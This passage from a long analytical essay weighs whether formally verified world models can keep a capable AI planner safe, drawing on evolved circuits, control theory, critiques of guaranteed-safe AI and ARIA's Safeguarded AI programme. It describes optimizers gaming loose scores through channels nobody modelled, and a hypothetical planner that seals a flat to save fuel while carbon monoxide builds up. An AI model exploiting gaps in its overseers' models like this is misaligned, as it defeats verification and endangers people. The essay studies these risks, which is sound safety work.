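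Nobody had designed the aerial. In 2003, an editing error in Bird, Layzell and colleagues' *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* gave the impression that the researchers had set it up themselves, and the journal later printed a correction crediting the circuits. How the search arrived at the arrangement is less clear. Graham-Rowe's *New Scientist* article *Radio emerges from the electronic soup* (2002) quotes Bird's guess that a single key mutation probably enabled the circuit to pick up radio frequencies.

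The explanation that the signals came from the computers is plausible and fits all the reported measurements, but the evidence for it is thin. The hand test shows that the inputs were sensitive enough to receive radio waves. However, the 2002 paper does not report the obvious test, which is to switch the computers off or shield the board and see whether the output disappears. The paper also says only that it "seems" some circuits had amplified signals in the air.

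Retellings also tend to simplify the result. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a single circuit with a near-perfect score. Bird and Layzell write of "some of the circuits" and "high fitness", without saying how many circuits there were. Readers of the shorter versions may also miss that half the runs produced oscillators that met the target.

### How a poor oscillator got a good score

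The radio needed two separate faults, one in the score and one in the designers' picture of the circuit.

Rewarding noise gave amplifiers an early advantage. Layzell intended this because an amplifier might later develop into an oscillator. But a few hundredths of a volt of noise would have earned few points if amplitude in the formula is in volts, like the frequency term. Most of a high score had to come from a steady frequency near the target. The computer checked steadiness over only 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles of a 25 kHz signal. A radio signal that held steady for that long could score well even if its frequency had changed by the time somebody looked at an oscilloscope.

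A stricter score would have rejected these circuits. Sampling for a whole second would have exposed their fluctuating frequency, and requiring 100 millivolts would have excluded their weak outputs. But the circuits would still have had an aerial. If a nearby machine had broadcast a strong, steady signal at 25 kHz, a circuit that amplified it would have passed any test of the output alone. To tell it from an oscillator, the experimenters would have had to find out where the signal came from, perhaps by repeating the test inside a metal enclosure.

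The loose score alone could not have produced a radio. In a simulation that omitted radio waves, an amplifier would have had nothing to receive, though the search might have found some other easy way to earn points.

Dharna and colleagues distinguish cases where an AI system exploits a badly defined objective from those where the objective may be right but the environment allows an unintended route to it. They put the radio in the second group, but it seems to belong in both, which makes it quite different from the tone discriminator. Thompson got the behaviour he had asked for, by means nobody understood. The radio circuits did not do the job, but the outside signal helped them appear to.

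Checking each winner against the circuit model would not have separated the circuits that worked from the ones that only scored well, because the model was too incomplete. The check would presumably have rejected the radios, since a model with no incoming radio signal predicts no such output, but it would also have rejected the real oscillators, as the simulation shows. Someone had to look at an oscilloscope to tell the radios from the oscillators.

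Dharna and colleagues conclude that once an optimizer is exposed to the real world, anything that can affect its objective may become part of its environment, including the wiring, the laboratory conditions and the people there. Bird and Layzell similarly write that evolved hardware "will potentially exploit any physical characteristic that can influence circuit behaviour". Such exploitation is not inevitable, since experiments in the same laboratory, with the same signals in the air, also produced ten working oscillators.

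### The soldering iron

Working oscillators could also depend on things outside the circuit diagram. Some ran until somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. The laboratory had high-quality power supplies and extensive filtering to keep such disturbances out, but Bird and Layzell concluded that the circuits were apparently sensitive to tiny, brief changes in their supply voltage.

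The oscillators could work without the soldering iron. When the researchers reloaded the same circuit onto the board, it worked whether the iron was on or off. The disturbance had stopped a running oscillation, and reloading the circuit restarted it.

The reloaded circuit oscillated only if the computer set the switches in the original order, even though every switch ended up in the same position whatever the order. Bird and Layzell suggest that oscillation depended on some initial condition, such as an electric charge left somewhere on the board, that arose only when the switches closed in a particular order.

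A circuit diagram shows which switches are open and closed but not the order in which they were set. In the notation used earlier, both ways of loading the circuit produce the same m but different values of h, and the circuit oscillates with only one of those values. The soldering iron may have stopped the circuit by disturbing the same h, although nobody showed this. The effect resembles the tone discriminator's hidden memory of how long a pulse has lasted, except that here the hidden state was set before the trial began.

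The search did not penalize circuits for this dependence. If the computer always set the switches in the same order, every trial included the required starting condition without anyone specifying it, so circuits that relied on it scored no worse for doing so.

### Pask's electrochemical ear

Bird and Layzell were more interested in the radio as a new sensor than as a failed oscillator. The search had made a board of transistors sensitive to radio waves, though no one had designed it to be. They knew of only one earlier device that had acquired a sensor in a comparable way, which the British cybernetician Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958.

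His device consisted of small platinum electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate solution, connected to a limited supply of current. Threads of metallic iron tend to grow between the electrodes where the most current flows. A thread conducts better than the solution around it, so later current tends to follow it, which helps preserve it. A thread that carries no current dissolves. Each growing thread puts out slender branches in many directions, and most of these branches disappear. Because the current is limited, threads compete for it, though neighbouring unstable ones can merge into a single structure.

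To train the device, a user watches outputs connected to some of the electrodes and supplies more current when the outputs behave as desired. The extra current allows more growth but does not specify what should grow. Temperature, vibration, magnetic fields and the chemistry of the solution also affect the threads, so structures that respond usefully to one of these influences can receive more current. Pask trained a device in about half a day to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. He also grew one that detected magnetism and another that responded to differences in acidity.

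Cariani (1998) lists Pask's device as an example of building new sensors, alongside the body's construction of new antibodies. Bird and colleagues take this idea from Cariani's earlier work and explain it by comparing a device's basic elements to the letters of an alphabet. A robot that learns new responses to its existing sensors forms new words from the letters it has, while a device that grows a sensor adds a letter. Bird and Layzell conclude that anyone modeling such a device would have to keep adding dimensions to the model as the device changed.

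Vibration is new to a model that begins with only the electrodes and their voltages, but it could affect the threads before Pask began training. Training made the effect large and useful. The radio worked the same way, since its copper tracks could pick up radio waves before the search connected them to an amplifier.

From these two devices, Bird and Layzell derive three conditions that a device must meet if selection is to shape it into a new sensor:

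- it must be situated in the physical world;
- its basic elements must have no fixed functional roles;
- those elements must be sensitive to a wide range of influences from their surroundings.

The first condition rests on their argument that an experimenter must specify every influence in a simulation in advance. Pask's device met the second condition because it began as unstructured raw material. Layzell's board met it because the transistors could operate outside their usual ranges and an open switch could act as an input. The third condition is needed because selection can't strengthen a response that the material does not have.

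The two examples show that a device meeting all three conditions can develop a sensor whether or not its designer wants one. Pask rewarded his device for responding to sound, but Layzell wanted a circuit that generated its own signal, and his score accidentally rewarded circuits that received radio signals. Two examples are not enough to show that all three conditions are necessary.

The second condition is also hard to judge, because a component can have a fixed role in the design model without having one physically. The manufacturer specified the cells of Thompson's chip as logic gates, but the search still found a use for their analogue behaviour. Similarly, nothing physically kept the open switches on Layzell's board to their role. An engineer who wants to rule out new sensors therefore has to check what physically keeps each part to its role.

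## The view that a fixed model cannot bound a capable planner

Some writers doubt that a proof about a fixed model could ever make it safe to carry out the plans of a very capable AI system. Bird and Layzell made much the same argument in 2002, before the proposals these writers criticise, to explain why a simulation could not have produced their accidental radio.

### The argument from simulation

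Bird and Layzell wanted to know how living things acquire new senses. The small bones of the mammalian middle ear, for example, evolved from jaw bones in amphibians and reptiles, which in turn evolved from gill supports in fish. Other researchers hoped to reproduce such changes by running evolutionary searches in simulated worlds. Bird and Layzell thought this practically impossible. Their argument starts from the two limits of simulation mentioned earlier:

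1. The programmer has to specify each outside influence on the device.
2. To save computation, the programmer leaves out influences that seem irrelevant.
3. The programmer has therefore fixed every possible interaction between the device and its surroundings before the search begins.
4. A device gains a truly new sensor only when the device, and not the programmer, determines which influences become useful signals.

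It follows that no search inside the simulation can produce a new sensor.

To make simulations more open-ended, some researchers had let the number of sensors change during the search or proposed replacing the explicit score with something like an energy level. Bird and Layzell answer that the programmer still decides in advance what can affect a sensor. They also reject the reply that a sensor might be new from the simulated creature's point of view, because picking an influence from a finite list is not constructing a sensor. They borrow the biologist Richard Lewontin's point that the world can be divided into ecological niches in infinitely many ways, and that only the presence of an organism shows which of these divisions are niches. In the same way, radio waves were not a signal for Layzell's board until a circuit used them.

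The argument works for most simulations, but its first premise is too strong. A programmer can simulate basic physics instead of listing interactions. If someone simulated the electromagnetic field around every piece of metal on the board, the copper tracks would act as an aerial even if the programmer knew nothing about radio. Such a simulation would take an enormous amount of computation, so the argument depends on the second premise, about computation. This is presumably why Bird and Layzell claim only a practical impossibility.

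Like a simulated search, a verifier works only with f, so it cannot account for a plan's effects through h.

### Why a more capable planner makes this worse

An older wiki entry on AI safety, *rich domain*, cites the evolved circuits, though the best-known critics of guaranteed-safe AI do not. It calls a domain rich, relative to our own intelligence, if the possible strategies are too numerous and irregular for us to find all the best ones and the known rules don't let us easily set absolute limits on what can happen. The entry's notes arrange examples on a spectrum from abstract tic-tac-toe, chess and Go to the internet and the real world. Tic-tac-toe played in the real world comes after abstract Go, presumably because a player there can do more than mark squares.

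*Rich domain* mentions the evolved radio and advises people working on advanced AI to assume that something smarter than they are may exploit the smallest gap in their reasoning, and to be slow to call any domain narrow. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) describes the related problem of an agent whose possible strategies we cannot all hold in mind. His example is a strong chess program playing a novice. The novice cannot imagine everything the program might do on the board, but knows that it will not knock the board over.

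A domain can meet one condition for richness without the other. A novice can prove that a chess program's bishop will never move from a white square to a black one, however good the program is. The proof requires no understanding of the program's strategy, because the rules of chess are complete. Superior intelligence alone therefore does not defeat a proof. The danger arises when the model omits something and the planner is better than the model's designers at discovering what is missing.

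*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) addresses a different problem from the one the sceptics raise, though its mathematical result may seem to support them. It concludes that no finite formal verifier, however much computing power it has, can prove every safe case safe once the cases become complex enough. Complexity here means the Kolmogorov complexity of an AI system's behaviour, which is roughly the length of the shortest program that would reproduce a record of that behaviour. The result would hold even if the world model were perfect, and it means only that a verifier must fail to certify some safe plans, whereas an omitted channel can lead it to approve a dangerous one.

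### Dickson on physics, chemistry and biology

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the guaranteed-safe proposal, later replied to its critics. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* singles out two critiques as the most substantive, Andrew Dickson's post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds.

Dickson's basic objection is that a proof applies to a system of symbols with fully specified rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology have no set of rules close to complete. Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the proposal, replies that physicists do know the fundamental laws governing everyday matter. Dickson also argues that even with complete rules, a verifier would need detailed data about the present state of the world, and getting such data is often the hardest and most expensive part of building a model.

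Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make the rover fail. They had no such proof about the landing itself, or even about a short circuit or a defective transistor in the computer running the software. He cites an analysis that attributes about 20 per cent of the risk in Mars missions to software. By that estimate, perfect software would leave about four fifths of the risk in place.

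Biology is even harder to predict. Dickson argues that predicting precisely how a new virus would affect people would require simulating the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced cell simulations covered 20 minutes of simulated time for a single, deliberately simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The starting data would be just as hard to get. A multi-year Google project mapped only about a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes (1.4 million gigabytes) of data.

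These figures show that precise prediction is far from possible, but they are weaker evidence about omitted channels. If engineers know that a quantity matters but cannot measure it exactly, their model can allow for a range of values. Ammann gives this reply and adds that a safety proof needs true limits, not exact forecasts. The defective transistor is a better example for the sceptics, because a model of the software has no variable for it and so has no range to widen.

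Dickson also argues that rough estimates will not be enough. An estimate that a DNA synthesis machine makes a dangerous pathogen 1 per cent of the time is of little use if somebody is trying to make it produce one. He quotes a warning from Dalrymple and colleagues that an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, which they give as a reason not to rely on testing AI systems. But people also have to test a world model against reality, and a capable planner might be better than they are at finding the situations in which it fails. This seems to me the most serious difficulty in Dickson's post, though he does not develop it quite this way.

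### Hatfield-Dodds on closed domains

Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes formal methods and maintains Hypothesis, a widely used tool that searches for inputs on which a program breaks its stated rules. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that reality is "partially unknown" as well as complicated. In his view, adding a world model moves the safety problem rather than solving it, because someone then has to show that the model matches the world closely enough. He would rather researchers spent that effort asking directly what could go wrong and why.

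His example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Omohundro, which he takes to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that whatever they make is safe for humans. He says this would take about a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Researchers had recently found that some RNA in the human gut assembles itself into rectangles, and nobody knew what it did there. The RNA is much closer to an omitted channel than Dickson's figures are, since nobody could have included a variable for it before its discovery. Omohundro replied that he meant something simpler, a machine that makes only sequences on an approved list, which a biosafety board might draw up. That machine needs no model of the human body, although the board still has to decide which sequences are safe.

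Hatfield-Dodds went further in a comment under Ammann's post, calling it "risible" to claim that non-vacuous sound overapproximations are feasible. A sound overapproximation is the conservative kind of model described earlier, which never excludes anything that can happen. It is vacuous if it allows so much that it rules out nothing useful. For the flat with the gas heater, a model in which the air might contain any gas at any concentration would be sound, but no plan for using the heater could pass a check against it. The sceptic claims that people who try to allow for everything they do not know will end up with models like this one.

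He also complained that advocates argue inconsistently. When discussing whether the method can work, they point to closed, well-understood domains and exclude others, such as natural language, but when arguing that it matters, they say that present and near-future AI systems need rigorous guarantees. He acknowledged that different people often make these two arguments. He thought monitoring a deployed system was an excellent idea, but that it would be pointless if people really believed they had a guarantee. This last complaint is hasty, because people whose guarantee depends on a model have good reason to watch for signs that the model is wrong.

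Recent work mostly supports the line Hatfield-Dodds draws around closed domains. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) places formal mathematics at one extreme, where the rules of the system are the whole relevant world and the gap between model and reality can almost disappear. Without further models, by contrast, a formal description of a computer chip cannot cover analogue effects, manufacturing variation, temperature, power, or side channels (physical by-products, such as timing, that leak information). Like Hatfield-Dodds, the paper concludes that people still have to check learned world models against reality.

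Hatfield-Dodds asked for a demonstration, and *Algebraic World Model* (2026) provides a small one. The system learns the rules of puzzle-like environments by acting in them, then writes the rules in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It can prove that some situations are reachable and others impossible, including for sequences of actions it has never tried. But these environments have discrete actions and immediate, visible feedback. The researchers have yet to test the method with richer hidden state, delayed effects or randomness.

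A proof that a situation is reachable describes a route to it, which anyone can test by following it. A proof that a situation is impossible has to cover every route, including those nobody has tried, so a single rule missing from the model can make its conclusion false. This matters for safety because a claim that a plan will never cause some harm is of the second, more fragile kind.

None of this shows that useful models of open domains are impossible. The *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* from ARIA, a British government research agency that funds work on the proposal, still lists as a research question which systems and behaviours people can model formally. Hatfield-Dodds may be right, but his comment gives no argument for his doubt.

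### What the sceptic still has to show

Bird and Layzell show that a search confined to a simulation will not discover a channel that the simulation omits. Limiting the damage from such a channel is a different task and may require much less knowledge. For example, an engineer can build a bridge to hold twice the expected load without knowing what might add the extra weight.

A verifier can do something similar with a disturbance bound, the largest total effect on the modelled variables that a proof allows unmodelled influences to have. If the bound is correct, the proof covers every omitted channel whose effects on those variables stay within it, including channels nobody has thought of. To defeat this approach, the sceptic must also argue that an omitted channel can either change the modelled variables by more than any reasonable allowance or do harm in variables that the specification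 cannot mention.

The tone discriminator gives some support to the claim about size. Whatever stored the length of the pulse was too slight for Thompson and Layzell to find, yet it determined whether the output was 0 or 5 volts. An allowance of 1 volt for hidden effects would have been far too small, while one of 5 volts would have been large enough but left the user unable to tell which tone was playing. The circuit turned a tiny difference into a large one through amplification and feedback, as do many processes outside electronics, for example when a rumour starts a run on a bank.

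However, the power supply kept the output between roughly 0 and 5 volts, whatever physics the search had found. Someone who only needed the voltage to stay below 6 could have relied on that limit without understanding the circuit. So a hidden effect can determine whether a device works and still be too small to break a safety limit. Whether the sceptic is right about the size of such effects depends on the system and on what its specification forbids.

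The evolved circuits offer much less support for the claim about unmentioned variables. In their case, the surroundings affected a device through a channel its designers left out, whereas the main worry about a planner is that its actions will affect the surroundings. The copper tracks that picked up radio waves could also have emitted them, but Bird and Layzell report no measurements of this.

Suppose a planner controls a gas heater and has to keep a flat at 20 degrees with as little fuel as possible. It can set the burner and close the air vents, and it closes the vents to keep warm air in. The model correctly predicts a warm room and a smaller bill, but it does not include carbon monoxide, which builds up. A more capable planner would also find and seal the draughts around the windows, which would save more fuel and make the air more dangerous. No allowance for error in the temperature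 would prevent this, because a disturbance bound applies only to variables in the model.

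## The view that an incomplete model can still give a valid bound

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI agree that every world model leaves something out. Ammann replies to sceptics that a safety proof needs a model that is sound, but not necessarily complete. A model is sound if everything that follows from it is true of the world, and complete if every truth about the system follows from it. Ammann's example is a model that gives only an upper bound of 50 on a temperature. The model can't predict the exact temperature, but the bound is enough to verify a specification that only forbids temperatures above 60.

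### Sound overapproximation

In the notation used earlier, the model f gives one next value for the tracked variables m. An overapproximation gives a set of possible next values instead, which can be written R(m, a). It is sound if the set always contains the true next value:

F(m, h, a) ∈ R(m, a) for every h that can arise

The verifier then checks every path that these sets allow. If all of them are safe, the real path is safe too, as long as the modeller has made the sets wide enough to include it. The argument doesn't use G, the equation for how the untracked part of the world changes, and the modeller doesn't have to list what h contains. This avoids Bird and Layzell's objection that a modeller must specify every influence in advance.

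Wider sets make soundness easier to achieve but leave less that a verifier can prove. Ammann illustrates this tradeoff with viruses. Dickson had argued that predicting a new virus's effects would require simulating a whole human body. Ammann replies that showing a virus cannot infect people takes far less. A modeller would check whether any pairing of a protein the virus encodes with a protein on the surface of human cells could let the virus in. Each calculation would involve a patch of cell membrane only about 100 nanometres in radius. The test would wrongly reject some useful gene therapies, since they also have to enter cells, but a virus that passed could not infect anyone.

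This seems a good reply to Dickson's figures, though Ammann admits that the wider biosecurity scheme built on it is too hard for present methods. The bound also covers only one kind of harm. The diphtheria bacterium makes its toxin only when it carries a gene from a virus. That virus never has to enter a human cell, so it could pass Ammann's test, and the result would be correct because the virus does not infect people.

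A model can also work well without being sound. Ammann mentions a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in a simulation that used three extra springs to represent the soft rubber of the bat. Ammann says the springs were accurate enough for the robot to beat most people, but nobody has certified how far they can differ from real rubber, which a proof about the robot would need.

It is also unclear what could certify that a model is sound. Dalrymple and colleagues define soundness mathematically, as a relation between an abstract model and a more detailed description of the same system. A mathematician can therefore prove that a model of a fluid is a sound abstraction of a model of its molecules, even if both models omit the same channel.

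### Uncertainty without probabilities

Someone who rolls a fair die doesn't know what number will come up but does know the chances. Often people don't know the chances either, which economists call Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight. The sets of probability distributions in Dalrymple and colleagues' world models allow for this uncertainty because the verifier has to check the worst case instead of an average.

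Proponents of this view recommend the approach especially for modelling human behaviour. A model that predicted people accurately would amount to a human-level AI system, and probably nobody could understand it. A list of things people might do is much simpler, and engineers can check it.

Their scale of world models runs from Level 0 to Level 5, with no world model at either end. At Level 0, the developers' assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data. At Level 5, the specification must hold in every possible world, so no omitted channel can make the proof false. But without a world model, a verifier can only check how a system's outputs relate to its inputs. It could prove that a program outputs only DNA sequences from Omohundro's approved list, but not that those sequences are harmless.

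Dalrymple and colleagues think that models at Level 4, the verified abstractions of physical law, would take immense computation. In their view, even a perfect model of physics would not be enough. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, also depends on the present state of human cells, which someone has to measure or infer. They expect real systems to mix levels, perhaps with very strict models of the sensors and looser ones of the people nearby.

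Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that good enough models must be possible if AI is dangerous at all. They point out that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI system that reliably carries out complicated plans, and infer that if a system can do this, people can build accurate models of the world it acts in. The electronics experiments are evidence against this inference, because Thompson's search produced its tone discriminator by trial and error, with no model of the chip. A planner could also predict everything its plan depends on and nothing else, like the one that sealed the flat to save fuel.

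### A disturbance bound in numbers

Suppose a planner can heat or cool a flat, and let x be the number of degrees by which the flat is warmer than the air outside. Every hour the flat loses a tenth of this difference. The planner adds or removes up to 1 degree, written u, and everything else, such as sunshine and cooking, adds or removes up to half a degree, written w:

x′ = 0.9x + u + w, with |u| ≤ 1 and |w| ≤ 0.5

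If x is between −15 and 15 now, then in an hour its size is at most 0.9 × 15 + 1 + 0.5 = 15. A flat that starts within 15 degrees of the outdoor temperature therefore stays within 15 degrees of it, whatever the planner does. For an allowance of W instead of 0.5, the same reasoning gives a limit of 10 × (1 + W).

The allowance of 0.5 is the disturbance bound. Suppose the disturbances the engineers know about never exceed 0.1, and they chose 0.5 to be careful, but they overlooked heat-producing machinery in the flat below. If the machinery adds at most 0.4 degrees an hour, the total is at most 0.5 and the guarantee holds, even though the engineers didn't know about the machinery. If it adds as much as 0.8, the total can reach 0.9, and the temperature difference can climb towards 19 degrees. The proof is still correct, but one of its assumptions is false. If the machinery also leaks carbon monoxide,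 no allowance for x is large enough, as with the sealed flat.

The example also shows the danger of replacing a range with a convenient probability distribution. Suppose the engineers treat w as random noise, equally likely to take any value between −0.5 and 0.5 and independent from one hour to the next. If the planner heats at full power, the model predicts a difference of about 10 degrees that very rarely exceeds 12, because the random values mostly cancel out. A machine that adds half a degree every hour stays within the same range, but its additions never cancel. The difference climbs towards 15, which is within the verifier's worst-case limit but above the limit of 12 based on independent noise.

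### Hidden effects that respond to the system

The machinery gives off the same heat whatever the temperature of the flat, but many omitted effects depend on the variables in the model. A refrigerator in a warm kitchen, for example, runs more and gives off more heat, which makes the kitchen even warmer. A fixed allowance can fail in such cases because the disturbance grows with x.

Suppose such a channel adds at most g degrees an hour for each degree of the largest difference so far, on top of the 0.1 from known disturbances. The largest difference that can persist, M, then satisfies

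M = 0.9M + 1 + 0.1 + gM, so M = 1.1 / (0.1 − g)

If g is 0.02, M is 13.75 and the original guarantee of 15 degrees still holds. If g is 0.05, M is 22, so the temperature stays bounded but can break the guarantee. As g approaches 0.1, M grows without limit, and at 0.1 or above the calculation gives no bound.

This is a simple case of what control engineers call the small-gain condition. A component's gain is the largest ratio of the size of its output to the size of its input. A steady push of 1 degree an hour eventually changes the flat's temperature by 10 degrees, so the modelled part of the system has a gain of 10. The hidden part has a gain of g. If the product of the two gains is less than 1, a disturbance shrinks each time it goes round the loop, and the system stays bounded.

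Engineers can use this condition without equations for the hidden part, but they still need an upper limit on g. The hidden part may have memory or respond in complicated ways, as long as its gain is small enough. The condition is conservative because it ignores the direction and timing of the response. A hidden channel that cooled the flat whenever it grew warm would help, but the calculation counts it as harmful.

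### The counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues

Control engineers learned in the early 1980s how much can depend on such a limit. They were studying adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings while they run and are useful when nobody knows the exact constants of the plant, the system being controlled. By the end of the 1970s, theorists had proved that several adaptive controllers would keep an unknown plant stable. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) concluded in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that the same controllers were likely to become unstable on real equipment.

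The plant in their well-known example appears in a later textbook, *Adaptive Control* (2024):

G(s) = 2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

An expression of this kind, called a transfer function, describes how much a system amplifies and delays a signal at each frequency. The designer's model contains only 2/(s + 1), a simple response that takes about a second. It omits the factor 229/(s² + 30s + 229), a much faster response that dies away in roughly a fifteenth of a second. For very slow signals, s is close to zero and the omitted factor is almost exactly 1, so an engineer who tested the plant with such signals would see hardly any sign of it.

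Suppose a controller multiplies the plant's output by a constant k and feeds the result back with the opposite sign. In the designer's model, this system is stable for every positive k. With the omitted factor included, it becomes unstable once k exceeds about 17. An adaptive controller that keeps raising k may therefore make the real plant unstable.

The stability proofs assumed that the designer knew the plant's relative degree, which in effect let the designer arrange the system so that no signal, however fast, would lag by more than a quarter of a cycle. The simple model meets this condition, but the full plant delays fast signals by up to three quarters of a cycle. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) likewise note that small "parasitic" time constants can destroy the property the earlier theory relied on.

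Rohrs and colleagues traced the trouble to the way the controllers adapt. The controller multiplies the error in the plant's output by another signal from the system, adds up the product over time, and uses the running total to adjust its settings. Suppose the signal is b + c sin(ω₀t) and the error is a sin(ω₀t + φ), two waves of the same frequency. The running total then includes the term

½ac cos(φ) × t

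Unless cos(φ) is zero, this term keeps growing even though neither wave does. The adapting part of the controller therefore has infinite gain, and no product of gains that includes it can be less than 1.

Infinite gain alone need not make the system unstable, because the timing of the feedback also matters. But if the rest of the loop delays the wave by half a cycle, the feedback strengthens the error instead of cancelling it. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in an earlier version under the same title, describe how the wave then grows until the gain round the whole loop exceeds 1 and the system becomes unstable. The full plant produces this delay at about 2.6 cycles a second, while the simple model can never produce it.

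A command signal containing a wave at the wrong frequency can start this process. A persistent disturbance of any frequency, even a constant one, can also cause instability by driving up the settings over time. The disturbance can be small, and the authors give the example of 60 Hz hum from the American mains supply, the counterpart of the 50 Hz hum that Layzell had to exclude from his experiments. They confirmed the argument with simulations in which the controllers became unstable.

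They did not recommend a more complete model. They wrote that there are always unmodelled dynamics at high enough frequencies, and that "it is futile to try to model these dynamics". The 1985 version discusses another possible remedy, varying the command signal enough for the controller to learn the plant's constants properly. This gives the system some tolerance for modelling error, but they warn that the tolerance may be extremely small. The variation also has to be mostly slow, because fast signals are among the causes of the instability.

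Theorists spent decades on repairs. Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, describe most of the earlier answers as qualitative or valid only under restricted conditions. Their controller uses projection, which keeps the adjustable settings inside fixed limits. They prove that the system stays bounded for any command signal and for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes the one in the counterexample. Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues, in *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, offer a related solution for linear plants whose internal states the controller can measure, with aircraft in mind.

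The textbook reaches the more practical conclusion that a well-designed adaptive controller can keep the plant stable with the simple model but needs a slightly richer one to perform well. By its rule, a simple model is acceptable if it matches the real plant over the frequencies that matter for the design.

This history supports Ammann's view in one respect: a guarantee does not require a complete model, since the repaired proofs cover dynamics that nobody has modelled exactly. But the proofs do require a description of the class the missing dynamics belong to. Engineers could describe that class because they had long experience of what their models leave out, mostly fast responses that barely affect slow signals. Nobody has comparable experience of what a world model for a powerful planner would leave out.

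### Where the allowance comes from

In the flat, the engineers got the figure of 0.1 from measurements and raised it to 0.5 out of caution. They had no basis in the data for choosing 0.5 rather than 0.9. If the machinery below had been running during the measurements, they would have seen larger errors and raised the allowance. The difficult case is a channel that is inactive during measurement and becomes active because of what the planner does.

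Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, proposes estimating the model's error continuously and separately for different situations. The paper's running example is a robot that delivers packages in a warehouse. After training mostly in the main corridor, the robot finds a shortcut it has rarely used. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but forklifts it has not encountered drive through it. The verifier would mark the shortcut as uncertified because the robot has too little experience of it. As the robot gathered data, the verifier would tighten or loosen its guarantees to match the measured error.

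This addresses a weakness of a single fixed allowance. A planner that searches for high-scoring plans is likely to favour places where the model is too optimistic, which often have little data. Delgrange also describes a stricter method, in which the system keeps every world model that fits the data and adopts a new policy only if it is an improvement in all of them. Existing versions of this method need a lot of data and do not scale to large problems.

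Delgrange presents a research agenda, so we don't yet know how well the combined scheme would work. It could help with the forklifts because the robot's specification already mentions collisions, but it would not reveal harm in a variable that nobody measures. A scheme that updates its guarantees during operation would also need its own proof of stability because, as the counterexample from control theory illustrates, a system that adjusts itself using its own errors can excite dynamics that the model omits.

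### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the British research agency ARIA, is the largest attempt described here to put these ideas into practice. ARIA originally planned to combine scientific world models with mathematical proofs to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI systems. One part of the programme would develop a language for world models and proofs, another would train AI systems to use it, and a third would apply the results to real problems.

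Nine teams received funding for applications in 2025. *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025), a University of Oxford announcement, describes two of the projects. One uses probabilistic models of business processes to check AI systems that analyse those processes. The other aims to coordinate electric vehicles, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid. The researchers say the lack of safety guarantees has kept grid operators from adopting a promising learning method, and they planned to write safety specifications and a set of test problems for it. Another team, which works on drug supply chains, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built a library of mathematical models, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page.

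The grid would have been a good test of disturbance bounds, since its physics is well understood but the behaviour of its users is not. However, the programme has since turned mainly to software. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he expected. He expected ordinary frontier AI to acquire most of the skills needed to write models and proofs, so the programme dropped its work on specialised systems for those tasks and decided to build a broader set of tools. For a first demonstration, he favoured a formally verified firewall to protect connections between pieces of critical infrastructure.

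ARIA later cancelled a planned second round of funding for applications that control physical systems, though it let the existing projects finish. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In 2026, a new funding call invited teams to build and verify security-critical components or to attack them.

Ammann reports in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised programme thesis of May 2026, that £18 million intended for machine learning has moved to the tools. Ammann also writes that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient. These changes respond to the pace of AI progress and the prospects for agreement, and are not evidence that sound world models failed. But they postpone the test that would most interest the sceptics. The programme plans to work on physical systems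 after cybersecurity, and it is due to end in 2027.

Much of the original theory remains. The thesis calls for a common mathematical language for combining discrete and continuous systems and representing both probabilities and Knightian uncertainty. A specification might limit the probability of harm relative to what it would be if the AI system did nothing. Engineers could use the language to state a disturbance bound precisely and combine it with other bounds, but they would still have to supply the bound's value.

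Ammann acknowledges that as AI systems take over the search for proofs, trust will rest mainly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. The thesis therefore proposes tools that help people audit both by pointing out edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. These tools could expose a carelessly chosen allowance, but the proposal includes no method for working out how large an allowance an unknown channel needs.

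The problem is smaller in cybersecurity, because programmers write the rules that software follows. The thesis cites seL4, a formally verified operating-system core that withstood sustained attacks by expert testers while running on real machines, including a helicopter with people on board. But software runs on physical chips, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into some verified systems by exploiting the hardware's physical properties. One of the programme's later aims, according to the thesis, is to verify code against models of the hardware, and those models will also need allowances for the effects they omit.

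## The view that the physical environment should be made to fit the model

A disturbance bound allows a proof to account for effects that the model omits. More often, engineers keep a simple model and restrict the physical system until the model describes it correctly. Every digital computer relies on this method. Some supporters of guaranteed-safe AI want to apply it to the machines that run a planner and the equipment the planner controls.

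### How designers keep the digital model true

According to Thompson, conventional designers split a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts interact. These restrictions also keep the model accurate. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands explain in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (1995) that designers who leave a physical property out of their model must also stop it from affecting how the finished circuit behaves.

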